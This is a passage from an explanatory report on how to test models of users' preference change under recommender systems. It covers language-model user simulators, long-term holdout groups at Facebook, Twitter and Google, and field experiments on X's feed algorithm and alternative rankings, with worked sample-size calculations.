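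Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera's *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (2025) gives more telling evidence about preference change. They fitted a choice model to six months of listening records from each of 1,262 people, who were between 12 and 25 years old at the start, and then simulated four more years. In the simulation, people favoured genres they had heard often or recently, and the recommender retrained on their simulated choices.

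The simulated and real tastes became less similar in every age group, fastest in the first two years. For the 13-year-olds, a group of 42, the similarity between real and simulated genres fell from 0.684 to 0.578 after a year and to 0.497 by age 17, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| 13-year-olds' newly discovered artists | First four weeks | One year later | At age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the Alternative genre, real | 17.1% | 15.7% | 12.9% |
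| Share in the Alternative genre, simulated | 21.1% | 23.8% | 21.6% |
| Number per four weeks, real | 13.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Number per four weeks, simulated | 18.7 | 18.8 | 8.9 |

The simulated teenagers' tastes changed only in response to their own past listening and the recommendations built on it. Real teenagers' tastes also change as they grow up, make friends and follow trends, so the simulation left out most of what a model of natural preference change has to capture. Part of the mismatch may also have arisen because the simulated recommender was not the one these listeners used, and because they also found music elsewhere. Even so, a model that matched people well over six months matched them poorly a few years later, and a platform that validated it on the first six months would have missed this.

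### Language models in place of users

Many researchers now simulate users by giving a language model a description of a person and asking it to respond as that person would. Such a simulator might capture the effects of friends, trends and growing up, which simple equations leave out. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes agents, each built from an interview with one of 1,052 Americans, that predicted the person's survey answers almost as well as the person's own earlier answers did. But matching a person's views at one time does not show that an agent's views would change as the person's do.

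Simulated people's preferences can also be too easy to infer. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), GPT-4o played people who edited texts to suit their own style. Its preferences were easier to infer than those of human participants because they were more extreme and more consistent. A method that recovers preferences well from simulated users may therefore do worse on real people.

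In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with a real platform. They took three months of complete records from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou and asked language models to predict what each user did next, from liking a video to complaining to customer service. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100. Three human annotators who received the same information averaged 56.11 on a sample of the tasks. Newer models may do better, but the pattern of errors matters here. The models overestimated how often users respond positively to content, which real users did less than 10% of the time. They also made users too similar to one another. The ratio of variation in one person's behaviour over time to variation between people was 0.29 in the real data and between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated users.

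A simulator with these biases would be poorly suited to detecting induced shifts. It would understate how often people ignore or reject what a recommender recommends, and it could miss a policy that drives different users in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues also point out that their test has no feedback loop, because the models predict responses to content that real users had already seen, so the predictions never affect what comes next.

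#### Simulated change over time

If a simulated user gives a different answer a year later, the cause may be only randomness in the language model. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared pairs of answers from simulated people with those of real people surveyed twice, ten days apart. The real people moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. Simulated people built by existing methods on a Qwen model did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, even though nothing had happened to them. A new method reduced this to 7.4% on the Qwen model but gave 0.4% on another model, Gemma, which would make simulated people far steadier than real ones. A designer should therefore measure how much simulated users change when nothing happens before interpreting how much they change under a policy.

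Richer life histories may help simulated agents change their answers as real people do. In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built agents for 100 members of a British household survey and updated them with each person's life events over fifteen rounds. They then compared the changes in the agents' answers between rounds with the changes in the real answers, using a measure on which 0 is a perfect match. With one small Llama model, agents that received only a demographic profile scored 0.389, while the updated agents scored 0.333. The improvement was similar with a Qwen model, but with a third model it was too small to rule out chance. The measure covers only the overall pattern of changes, so a population of agents could score perfectly even if it gave the right changes to the wrong people.

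In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this difference between groups and individuals. They surveyed 1,034 American adults three times between September and November 2026 about the economy and their own finances. Their simulation used the first round of answers and the news that followed to predict how each person's confidence would change over eight weeks. The language model finished training before the survey began, so it could not have learned the outcome.

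The simulation predicted changes between groups very well. Across fourteen comparisons, such as stockholders against everyone else, the predicted and actual changes in the gap between groups had a correlation of 0.93, or 0.77 without the three comparisons between political parties. The correlation for individuals was 0.089, which is better than chance but explains less than 1% of the differences in how people changed. Nearly all of the success came after the midterm elections and a fall in share prices. The individual correlation was 0.005 in the quieter first four weeks.

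Lin, Yin and colleagues predicted confidence in the economy rather than a taste for cooking videos, and they predicted an actual future rather than a counterfactual one. Still, their model did better on populations than on individual histories, as did the model in the 2022 simulation. These results give some reason to hope that a model could predict average natural change, at least when a major public event drives it. A slow change like Nora's loss of interest in cooking looks much harder to predict.

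#### When the simulated user becomes someone else

With a language model, a designer can also run an experiment that is impossible with people. The designer describes Nora to the model, gives one copy of her a year of the deployed system and another a year of random recommendations, and compares them. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that this comparison can mislead because the two copies may not be the same person.

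A description such as "a 34-year-old woman who watches cooking videos" leaves most of a person unspecified, and a language model fills in the rest from whatever else it reads. The model has learned from text about the real world, where people who see a lot of political content have often sought it out. When it reads that Nora's feed was full of politics, it may infer that she was already interested in politics before she saw the feed.

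Suppose 30% of people who fit Nora's description are interested in politics, and neither feed changes anyone's interest. The random feed reveals little about its user, so 30% of the simulated Noras with that feed are interested. The political feed suggests an interested user, so the model simulates one 60% of the time. The experiment's estimate is then that the recommender raised interest in politics by 30 percentage points, when its true effect was zero.

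Lin, Yun and colleagues write *L* for the description, *X* for everything true of the person, and *A* for the treatment. A randomised trial averages over the same population, P(*X* | *L*), in both groups, whereas the simulated experiment averages over P(*X* | *A*, *L*), which can differ between the groups. Carroll and colleagues did not have this problem, because they fixed their simulated users' starting preferences in the program before any recommendations arrived.

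Lin, Yun and colleagues propose checking simulations with a negative control, a question whose answer the treatment cannot affect. A designer could ask both copies of Nora how she voted before she installed the app. If the answers differ systematically between the two feeds, the feeds have changed who the model is simulating. They found such differences in several major families of language models. They could reduce the bias by adding facts to the description that were relevant to the treatment and the outcome. Less relevant facts helped only sometimes and could make the bias worse. In Nora's case, the designer would add her past interest in politics but not her height.

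The check can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out. If the control question has little to do with the traits that matter, both copies may give the same answer even though only one of them began the year as a politics enthusiast.

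## Long-term randomised holdout groups on real platforms

Real people have tastes before a platform assigns them a feed, so the feed cannot change those earlier tastes, as it can with a user simulated by a language model. Randomly assigning real users is therefore the most direct way to test what a model predicts under the baseline policy. Many platforms already keep a holdout group, a set of randomly chosen users who stay on a baseline version of the product, often for months or years, while everyone else gets the new version. They usually do this for commercial reasons. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes teams that set goals for six to twelve months of work and judge the result against a holdout group that received none of the new features.

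### Building the group and testing a prediction

A platform should draw the holdout group before its members have been exposed to whatever the test withholds. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5% of users, whom it picks when they open an account. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) studies this group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar group at Twitter, now X. When Twitter introduced a personalised timeline in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the old one, which showed posts newest first, and it assigned later accounts in the same way. If a platform instead moved long-standing users to the baseline, it would measure what happens when people stop using the system, and their earlier years of use would affect the result.

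The platform then logs what it offered each person, what they picked and which version of the software they had. Without a record of the offers, a choice model cannot infer preferences from clicks. The designer also needs surveys to measure anything beyond clicks.

To test a model of natural change, the designer gives it the holdout users' January data and records its forecast before seeing the December data. Suppose the holdout users' average liking for politics was 0.24 in January, and the model predicts 0.30 for December. If the December average is 0.36, with a margin of error of 0.02, the model has missed about half of the natural growth. The designer can repeat the comparison separately for people who began as cooking fans or as news readers, to catch errors that cancel out in the overall average. The designer can also train the model on holdout data, but must then keep some holdout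 users out of the training data for the test.

A holdout test should last as long as the period the model forecasts. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with staff from 15 platforms, reports that typical experiments run for between three days and three months. Participants from social media estimated that the effect of a ranking change on daily use has a half-life of about a month. If the gap between the effect and its final size halves each month, a two-week test would capture 29% of the effect and a three-month test 88%. Preferences may well change more slowly than daily use. In the study by Ungruh and colleagues, the simulated teenagers diverged from the real ones over years.

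### The post-period

Suppose that at the end of the year, people with the deployed system pick politics 60% of the time and people in the holdout pick it 30% of the time. This gap could arise without any difference in preferences if the system offers more politics. A choice model can correct for the difference in offers, but the result then depends on how accurate the choice model is.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, solved a version of this problem at Google. They wanted to know whether people learn to ignore ads after seeing poor search ads, which they call ads blindness, and whether good ads have the opposite effect. In their design, two groups first get the same product for a while, to confirm that they behave alike. One group then gets a different version, usually for about three months. Finally, both get the same product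 again, so any difference in their behaviour during this last stage, the post-period, comes from what they experienced before.

Hohnhold and his co-authors found it "basically impossible" to isolate the learned change while the groups had different versions, because it was usually much smaller than the immediate effect of the new version. That immediate effect also varied with the seasons and with other product updates.

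A post-period gives no result until the treatment has ended. To follow the change as it happened, the team added another group. Each day, Google drew a fresh random set of browsers from a large pool that normally had the old version, and gave them the new version for that day only. On any given day, this group and the long-term group both saw the new version, but only the long-term group had been seeing it for weeks.

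Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, at about the same rate each time. The learned change after *t* weeks is *a*(1 − *e*<sup>−*bt*</sup>), where *a* is its final size and *b* is the shared learning rate. This is a small model of preference dynamics that has been tested on real users, although only for whole populations. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) attribute the change to the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google later cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half.

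When the experiment tests a recommender, both groups should also get a feed that ignores their histories in the post-period, such as the same random mix of videos for a week. The same personalised recommender would show them different videos, because one person's history would contain a year of political clicks and another's would contain none. If the groups then pick politics 38% and 32% of the time, only 6 of the original 30 percentage points reflect a lasting difference between the people, and the other 24 came from what each feed offered.

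If everyone also had a week of the same mix in January, and the holdout group picked politics 25% of the time, its rise to 32% estimates natural change on the same scale. This assumes that the two weeks' videos were comparable, which may be hard to arrange if there is an election in December. People may also learn a habit rather than a taste. Ads blindness could be either, since someone may have stopped noticing ads without liking them any less.

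### What the long holdouts found

Four well-documented tests ran for a year or more. Only one of them measured a preference separately from use of the product.

| Test group | What its members received | Length | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, minimum integrity holdout | Ranking with fewer signals of quality | 2 years | Activity |
| Facebook, notification test | Only the more relevant notifications | Over 1 year | Time spent |
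| Twitter, chronological timeline | Posts in order, newest first | 4 years at the time of the study | Which posts people saw |
| Facebook, ad-free group | Almost no ads | 9 years at the time of the study | Time spent, and the price of giving up Facebook |

In the minimum integrity holdout, the biggest effects came from switching off the signals Facebook called "clickbait" and "adsfarm". After a month, users in the holdout were more active than other users by most measures and saw around 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active. Cunningham and colleagues take the first result from an internal Facebook document and the second from a 2023 book by Horwitz, and they don't say how large the later fall was. Still, a model that passed its test after one month would have had the direction of the two-year effect wrong.

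The effect in the notification test reversed in the opposite direction. According to Sigerson and colleagues, people who received fewer, more relevant notifications spent less time on Facebook at first but more after a year. Most of the workshop's participants thought such reversals were uncommon. An effect can also keep growing in one direction, as the effect of extra advertising did at the music service Pandora.

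Neither Facebook test can confirm that its result came from a slow change in preference, such as people tiring of clickbait or coming to appreciate an app that interrupts them less. Members of the integrity holdout might have liked clickbait as much as ever but stopped trusting Facebook to show them anything else, or the keenest users might have left.

The Twitter study shows how much exposure can differ between two policies. Nearly two million people in the holdout used Twitter on a typical day, and Huszár and colleagues compared them with a random 4% of users who had the personalised timeline. In Canada, personalisation increased the reach of tweets by Conservative legislators by 167% and that of Liberal ones by 43%. Another study of the same holdout, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that its members saw about 38% fewer posts a day. A preference-dynamics model needs data on what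 people see under each policy as an input. But nobody measured whether the two groups' political views had diverged.

Twitter also kept personalising search results, trends, notifications and suggestions of whom to follow for everyone, including the holdout group. The holdout could therefore test only forecasts of how people change with a newest-first timeline in an otherwise personalised app.

Unlike the other holdouts, Facebook's ad-free group has been used to measure a preference. In March and April 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, including 13,449 from the holdout. They made each person one offer to give up Facebook for a month for an amount picked at random from nine values, such as $50. Participants knew that Facebook might select them and hold them to their choice, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

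People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey than people in the ad-free group. The median amount they would accept to give up Facebook was $31.04, compared with $31.95 in the ad-free group. The 95% interval for the difference ran from $3.06 less to $1.25 more for people who saw ads, so the data are compatible with no effect or a modest one. Someone inferring preferences from time spent would have expected a clear difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook.

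The survey measured people's preference for having Facebook at all, which gives little evidence of their tastes within it, and measured it only once. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair, but without a valuation from the day people joined, the survey cannot show how either group's valuation had changed. It therefore cannot test a model of natural change over nine years. Five of the seven authors worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, while doing the research. Researchers generally have to work for the platform to get access to such holdouts.

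None of the four tests compared a preference-dynamics model's forecast with the holdout group's later preferences. The groups were suitable for this comparison in many ways, but the main thing they lacked was a repeated measure of preference.

### How many people it takes

Suppose the outcome is a survey answer, and the designer measures effects in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much people differ from one another. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two averages is √(2/*n*). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, *d* has to be 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8 is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the same multiple to work out the smallest difference they could have detected. Setting *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving gives

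*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

| Effect, in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

The effects are likely to be small. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes seldom shift attitudes such as satisfaction or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. A platform can easily get data on 17,400 people per group from its logs, but it may not get that many survey responses. If 2% of the people invited respond, it has to invite 870,000 per group, nearly half of the daily users in Twitter's holdout.

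Measuring preferences at the start of the test reduces the required sample size. If people's January and December answers have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the January answer multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.7 gives a factor of 0.51, which reduces the sample from 17,400 to about 8,900. The reduction is smaller in longer tests because the two answers become less correlated as the time between them grows.

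Dropout also raises the required sample size. If the analysis needs 8,900 people per group and only 60% are still there in December, the designer has to start with 8,900 / 0.6, or about 14,800 per group. Switching between versions raises it further by diluting the treatment. Twitter let people with the personalised timeline switch temporarily to the newest-first one, and Huszár and colleagues rightly kept them in their original group, because removing them would have undone the randomisation. If a tenth of a group in effect gets the other version, the average effect shrinks by a tenth and the required sample grows by 23%.

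All these figures are for comparing two groups. Checking a forecast of natural change takes only one group, the holdout, because the forecast is a fixed number with no sampling error. The formula becomes 7.84 / *d*², so a holdout of about 8,700 people would be enough to detect an error of 0.03.

Finding no significant error is not enough to pass a model, because a test with ten people would find none either. The designer should decide beforehand how large an error is tolerable, and pass the model only if the measured error, plus or minus its margin, stays within that limit. With 8,700 people, the margin is 0.021. If the limit is 0.03 and the measured error is 0.02, the true error could be as high as 0.041, so the model does not pass.

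### Other users, and a product that keeps changing

Members of Twitter's holdout saw posts that friends with the personalised timeline had chosen to share. Huszár and colleagues expect this to make the groups more alike, so that their comparison understates the effect of personalisation. Because some of the system's influence reaches the holdout, a model of natural change that matches the holdout perfectly will count that influence as natural.

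One remedy is to assign whole towns or circles of friends to the same version. People in the same circle resemble one another, so each person adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*c*, where *m* is the number of people in a circle and *c* is the correlation between their answers. With circles of 100 and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about 3, and the required sample rises from 17,400 people per group to about 52,000.

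Even that would not account for creators who make their videos to suit the deployed recommender. Cunningham and colleagues note that the long-running chronological groups on several platforms measured only the effects on viewers. To include creators, a platform would have to hold out entire countries, or other markets that share little content, and it would have few of those to randomise.

How much this matters depends on the claim. An ordinary holdout comes close to estimating what Nora's preferences would be in December if her feed were different and the rest of the world were unchanged. That is probably the right comparison for a penalty on the recommendations she personally receives, but it is the wrong one for a claim about what people would like if the recommender had never existed.

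The deployed system also changes during the test. Twitter's engineers used differences between the two groups to improve the personalised timeline, so the treatment depended partly on the experiment's results. An algorithm that retrains on new data changes even if no engineer edits it. Sigerson and colleagues suggest treating a person's outcome as the result of a sequence of versions, *Y*(*Z*₁, *Z*₂, …, *Z*ₜ). A year-long test then estimates the effect of that year's sequence, the last version of which may have been in use for only a month.

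A platform could freeze one version for a small extra group, but that group would be left with an ageing product. It could also start a new group every few weeks. On any given day, people who joined the test in January and people who joined in June would then be using the same version, but would have been exposed for different lengths of time. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value*, compare each group with the newest arrivals on the same day and give more weight to the more precise comparisons. They added artificial effects to two weeks of real click records from 41,768 users. Their 95% intervals for learned change averaged 0.38 wide, against 0.76 for Google's daily comparison and 1.08 for a method that follows only the first people to join.

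A random or newest-first baseline feed is easier to keep constant than the deployed system because it has no model to retrain, although its catalogue will change. A designer who only wants to test a forecast of natural change can therefore ignore much of what happens to the deployed system, except for effects that spill over into the holdout group.

### People the data miss

A short test over-represents frequent users. Suppose a platform has 20 people who visit every day and 70 who visit once a week, with the weekly visits spread evenly across days. A one-day test would include all 20 daily users and 10 of the weekly ones, so daily users would make up two-thirds of the sample but only 22% of all users. Sigerson and colleagues call this activity bias and point out that the sample excludes people who never visit during the test. If heavy users' tastes are already settled, the test would underestimate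 natural change.

Sampling from the list of accounts, rather than from whoever visits, avoids the problem for logged behaviour, but surveys are harder. Facebook placed the invitation to the ad-free survey in people's news feeds, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues weighted the answers to represent everyone who had used Facebook in the past 30 days. The weights correct for how often those people visit but cannot represent people who had left.

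People leaving distorts the results more when one version of the platform drives more of them away. On several platforms, people with chronological feeds returned less often than others for months or years, so this is a likely problem for the kind of baseline a designer would want to use. Suppose a holdout of 1,000 people gets a random feed, their tastes never change, and half of them like politics. The feed bores the politics fans, and half of those leave, while everyone else stays. Of the 750 who remain, 33% like politics, down from 50%, so a designer who looks only at active users would conclude that interest in politics naturally fades.

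A larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting its bias. Simionato and colleagues offer a solution for clicks. In their simulation, ads placed between streams raise clicks by 0.32 in the first week. The long-run effect on people who stay is only 0.02, but the ads also make people leave sooner. Their method multiplies clicks per active user by the share of users still active and adds up the results over time, which gives a total effect of −0.70.

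The solution works for clicks because people who have left the platform don't click on anything there, so zero is the correct number to enter for them. It doesn't work for preferences, because Nora still likes or dislikes politics after deleting the app, and no preset number can replace her answer. The platform would have to collect contact details in January and pay people to answer in December, whether or not they still use the app.

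Failing that, it can report bounds. In the example, 250 of the original 1,000 people are known to like politics and 250 have left, so the true share is between 25% and 50%. That range includes the right answer but is far too wide to confirm a forecast meant to be accurate to a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

### Which changes get a long test, and who bears the cost

Long tests are expensive, and platforms do not choose at random which changes to test this way. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer. They report that teams usually stop an ordinary experiment early if its effect is very large, especially if it is obviously bad, and reserve dedicated long holdouts for the changes they consider most important. Long tests therefore provide little evidence about policies that change people a great deal.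 Carroll and colleagues' model underestimated the influence of these same policies in simulation. Choosing some launches for long tests at random would help, provided the platform continued the tests when early results were unremarkable.

Stopping early is often the decent thing to do, though. A holdout withholds an improvement from some people or gives them a worse product, and engineers have to keep an old version running. Members of Facebook's ad-free group benefited, but members of its minimum integrity holdout got more clickbait for two years. Even a neutral-sounding baseline can be worse for people. In one analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 8% more of the posts that Twitter's chronological group saw were "marginally abusive". A purely random feed would be tedious for a week, and probably nobody would tolerate it for a year.

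Platforms can limit the harm from holdouts. Meta tests its enforcement by leaving a small share of rule-breaking content up for at most 28 days, but never delays action on severe violations such as child exploitation imagery, according to its policy page *Integrity holdouts* (updated March 2026). Similar limits would suit a recommender holdout, which could keep its safety filters and exclude children. However, a 28-day limit would make it impossible to test preference change over a year.

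For a long test, a platform could instead ask people to consent to a study of several feeds without telling them which one they would get, and randomise among those who agree. The people in Facebook's ad-free study likewise did not know which group they were in, which kept expectations about ads from affecting their answers. A comparison between the consenting groups would be fair, but it would describe only people willing to accept a year of possibly random videos. There is also a case for worrying less about the holdout and more about everyone else. If the designer suspects that the deployed system manipulates people, the 99% of users outside the holdout are already in the riskier group, and they did not consent to that either.

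## Field experiments that measured attitudes and preferences directly

Facebook and Twitter kept holdout groups for years but rarely asked the people in them what they thought or wanted. Academic researchers have run shorter trials in which they randomly assigned people to different feeds or chatbots for a few weeks or months and compared their survey answers.

A designer could test a preference-dynamics model on these trials, much as on a holdout group, by recording the model's predicted difference between the groups before looking at the results. The conclusions a designer could draw from a correct prediction depend on what the comparison group experienced and whether the survey measured the kind of preference the model describes.

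### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, users of X could choose between two feeds. The default algorithmic feed picked and ordered posts for each user, including some from accounts the user did not follow. The chronological feed showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. They ran the experiment without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

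Before the study, 76% of these people had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments, which measured the effects of turning the algorithm on for chronological users and turning it off for algorithm users.

The main outcome was an index of political attitudes, built from questions about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off moved the index 0.017 in the same direction, too little to distinguish from zero.

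| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Hold a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The "off" result is informative because the sample was large. Its P-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a reversal close to the size of the "on" effect.

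Many simple models would have failed this test. One is mere exposure, in which people's preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever they see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that posts average 0.6 on a conservatism scale in the algorithmic feed and 0.4 in the chronological one, and that long-time users of each feed have settled at those values. If preferences close half the gap in seven weeks, people who switch the algorithm on move from 0.4 to 0.5, and people who switch it off move from 0.6 to 0.5. The model predicts equal and opposite shifts, but X's users shifted in only one of the two cases.

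#### Accounts that stay followed

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts by political activists, and 58% fewer posts by news outlets. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, while those who switched it off kept following the accounts they already followed.

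The chronological feed shows posts from accounts a person follows, so the algorithm can have a lasting effect on that feed by changing whom people follow. If people who had started on the chronological feed had returned to it after seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts they saw from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than for people who never switched. The trial directly measured this carry-over in what people would see, but it did not return them to the chronological feed and survey them again.

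The attitudes of people who switched the algorithm off could have persisted either because their preferences had changed permanently or because the accounts they still followed kept renewing preferences that would otherwise have faded. Researchers could test these explanations by having people also clear their list of followed accounts, which nobody in the trial had to do. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people deactivated Facebook altogether. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivation in 2018 reduced political polarisation, which fits the idea that followed accounts sustain attitudes. But deactivation also removes everything else on Facebook, so this evidence is weak.

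If followed accounts matter, a preference-dynamics model must track them. The method Carroll and colleagues used in 2022 to reconstruct a user's counterfactual past starts from estimated initial preferences and drops the rest of the user's state. A platform that applied it unchanged would leave out the followed accounts, even though it has a perfect record of them.

The asymmetry could also arise because different kinds of people chose each feed. The chronological users were slightly older and better educated, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such traits, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to a new one. The University of St. Gallen's public summary, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), presents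 followed accounts as the full explanation, which is more than the study supports.

#### Off is not the same as never on

Whatever the mechanism, taking the recommender away cannot show a designer what Nora's preferences would have been if she had never used one. Suppose the platform moved her to a newest-first feed in December and surveyed her in February. She would probably be as keen on politics as before, and a careless analyst would conclude that the recommender had never influenced her.

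Even among the people who stayed on the chronological feed, many had probably used the algorithmic feed earlier, because it was X's default and they had to opt out of it. The figure of 0.12 is best read as the effect of seven weeks' exposure on people who had chosen to avoid the algorithm. A model should predict that effect, and one that correctly predicts the algorithm's effect on new users could still fail to match it.

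The trial also cannot test a forecast of natural change. The first survey covered party allegiance and feelings towards the parties, but the questions in the attitude index appeared only in the final survey. As with Facebook's ad-free group, we therefore don't know how much those attitudes changed among people who stayed on the baseline feed. A model could overestimate the change under both feeds by the same amount and still predict the difference between them exactly.

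Not all of these attitudes are preferences. Ranking policy areas by importance is a comparative evaluation, so it is a preference in the philosophers' sense. An opinion on whether a criminal investigation is acceptable is closer to a judgement about facts and law. The decision to follow an account is the outcome most like the choices recommender models usually predict. Neither experiment detectably changed party allegiance or affective polarisation (the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one). We would learn little about commitments at that level from a model that predicts what someone will watch tonight.

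### The null result on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, the political content of the feeds changed substantially and people used the platforms less, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

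The study only tested switching the feed algorithm off, among people who had already been using it. Switching it off would change nothing if the algorithm had never influenced them, or if it had influenced them years earlier and the influence had lasted. Many people took the lack of change as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence, but models based on either explanation would predict it, so the study provides hardly any evidence about which is right.

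The comparison group is also disputed. Meta changed its ranking during the study, so the people who kept the algorithmic feed may not have had the usual one. Bagchi and colleagues raised this in a 2024 letter to *Science*, which Gauthier and colleagues cite when they warn that platforms can change an algorithm mid-study without researchers knowing. If the changes made the default feed milder, they would have brought it closer to the chronological feed and made any effect harder to find.

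The objection doesn't invalidate the experiment, because assignment was random and the result still describes the two feeds as they were that autumn. But the result may not apply to Meta's algorithm at other times. To test a model against such a study, a designer would have to give it a record of the posts people saw each week, because the algorithm's name would not identify the policy.

### Five new algorithms over six months

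Unlike the studies above, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five feeds that the platforms did not offer. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds, sent the posts to the researchers' server and displayed an altered version. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, and the final sample contained 9,386 people.

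The control group kept each platform's default ranking. Two of the new algorithms moved posts up if they showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and one of those also moved insults and outrage down. The third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. The fourth replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both sides, and the fifth added stories from 95 news outlets.

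Across all five algorithms, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group (standard error 0.012, 95% interval about −0.050 to −0.004). On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other fell by about 1.5 points, from an average of around 40, but the change in this narrower measure was not significant at the usual 5% level. Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes in advance, and affective polarisation was one of three that showed a significant effect. A result so close to the threshold needs repeating, but the researchers point to similar findings elsewhere. In a ten-day experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues reduced the gap by 2.1 points by moving hostile posts down the feed.

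The trial has some advantages over the study on X. Participants did not know which ranking they had, whereas Gauthier's participants had to select their own feed. Stray and colleagues also asked about polarisation before the treatment began, so they could compare each person's answers over time. But their control group used the platforms' own algorithms, so the change in its answers shows how people's feelings developed under those algorithms during an election. None of the five alternative rankings is a natural baseline either, because the researchers chose them all for their potential to improve how people felt or what they knew.

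For a designer, the most useful part of the trial may be its logs. Carroll and colleagues hoped to train their model on data from many diverse policies, and Stray and colleagues logged 196 million items that participants saw and 84 million reactions to them, under six policies. A designer could train a model on the data from five policies and compare its predictions with the logged behaviour under the sixth, which could be a demanding test of predicted choices. The surveys are too imprecise for a similar test of predicted attitudes. The estimated fall in polarisation ranged from 0.011 to 0.044 standard deviations across the five algorithms, each with a standard error of nearly 0.02, so a model could get their order completely wrong without the designer being able to tell from the surveys.

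The model would also have to account for social media use that the extension did not affect. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, and people could join with as little as 30% of their social media use on a desktop. A participant assigned to an alternative algorithm might therefore still have seen the default feed most of the time, on their phone.

#### Who answered the last survey

At sign-up, 16,823 people completed the first survey. The second, just before the election, had 5,700 responses, and the third, in January, had 3,739. Much of the loss came from thousands of people who removed the extension within a week. The new algorithms cannot have caused these removals, because all participants kept the default ranking for at least their first 14 days. Stray and colleagues suspect the cause was confusion about payment. Of the 9,386 people who stayed for at least a week, 40% answered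 the last survey.

Stray and colleagues checked whether dropout differed between the groups. About 53% of the sample answered at least one of the two later surveys, and the rate was 0.3 percentage points higher among treated participants than in the control group. No single algorithm's response rate differed from the control group's by more than 2.2 points, and none of the differences was significant. They also built a score to predict who would respond from traits such as education, income and initial polarisation, which worked equally well in the treated and control groups. This is fairly good evidence that dropout did not create the difference in polarisation.

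They also state that people who left do not differ significantly from those who stayed, but their analysis does not establish this. Their score helped predict who would answer, so the people who answered differed in background from those who did not. The comparison is probably fair for people who keep a research extension installed and answer surveys months later. Other people's feelings may respond differently, so a model that fits this sample could be wrong about them.

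### Conversations with AI assistants

AI assistants have no ready equivalent of the newest-first feed that an experiment could use as a baseline. The comparison group could use a different assistant, discuss other topics with the same assistant, talk to a person, or talk to no one. Each baseline defines "natural" preference change differently.

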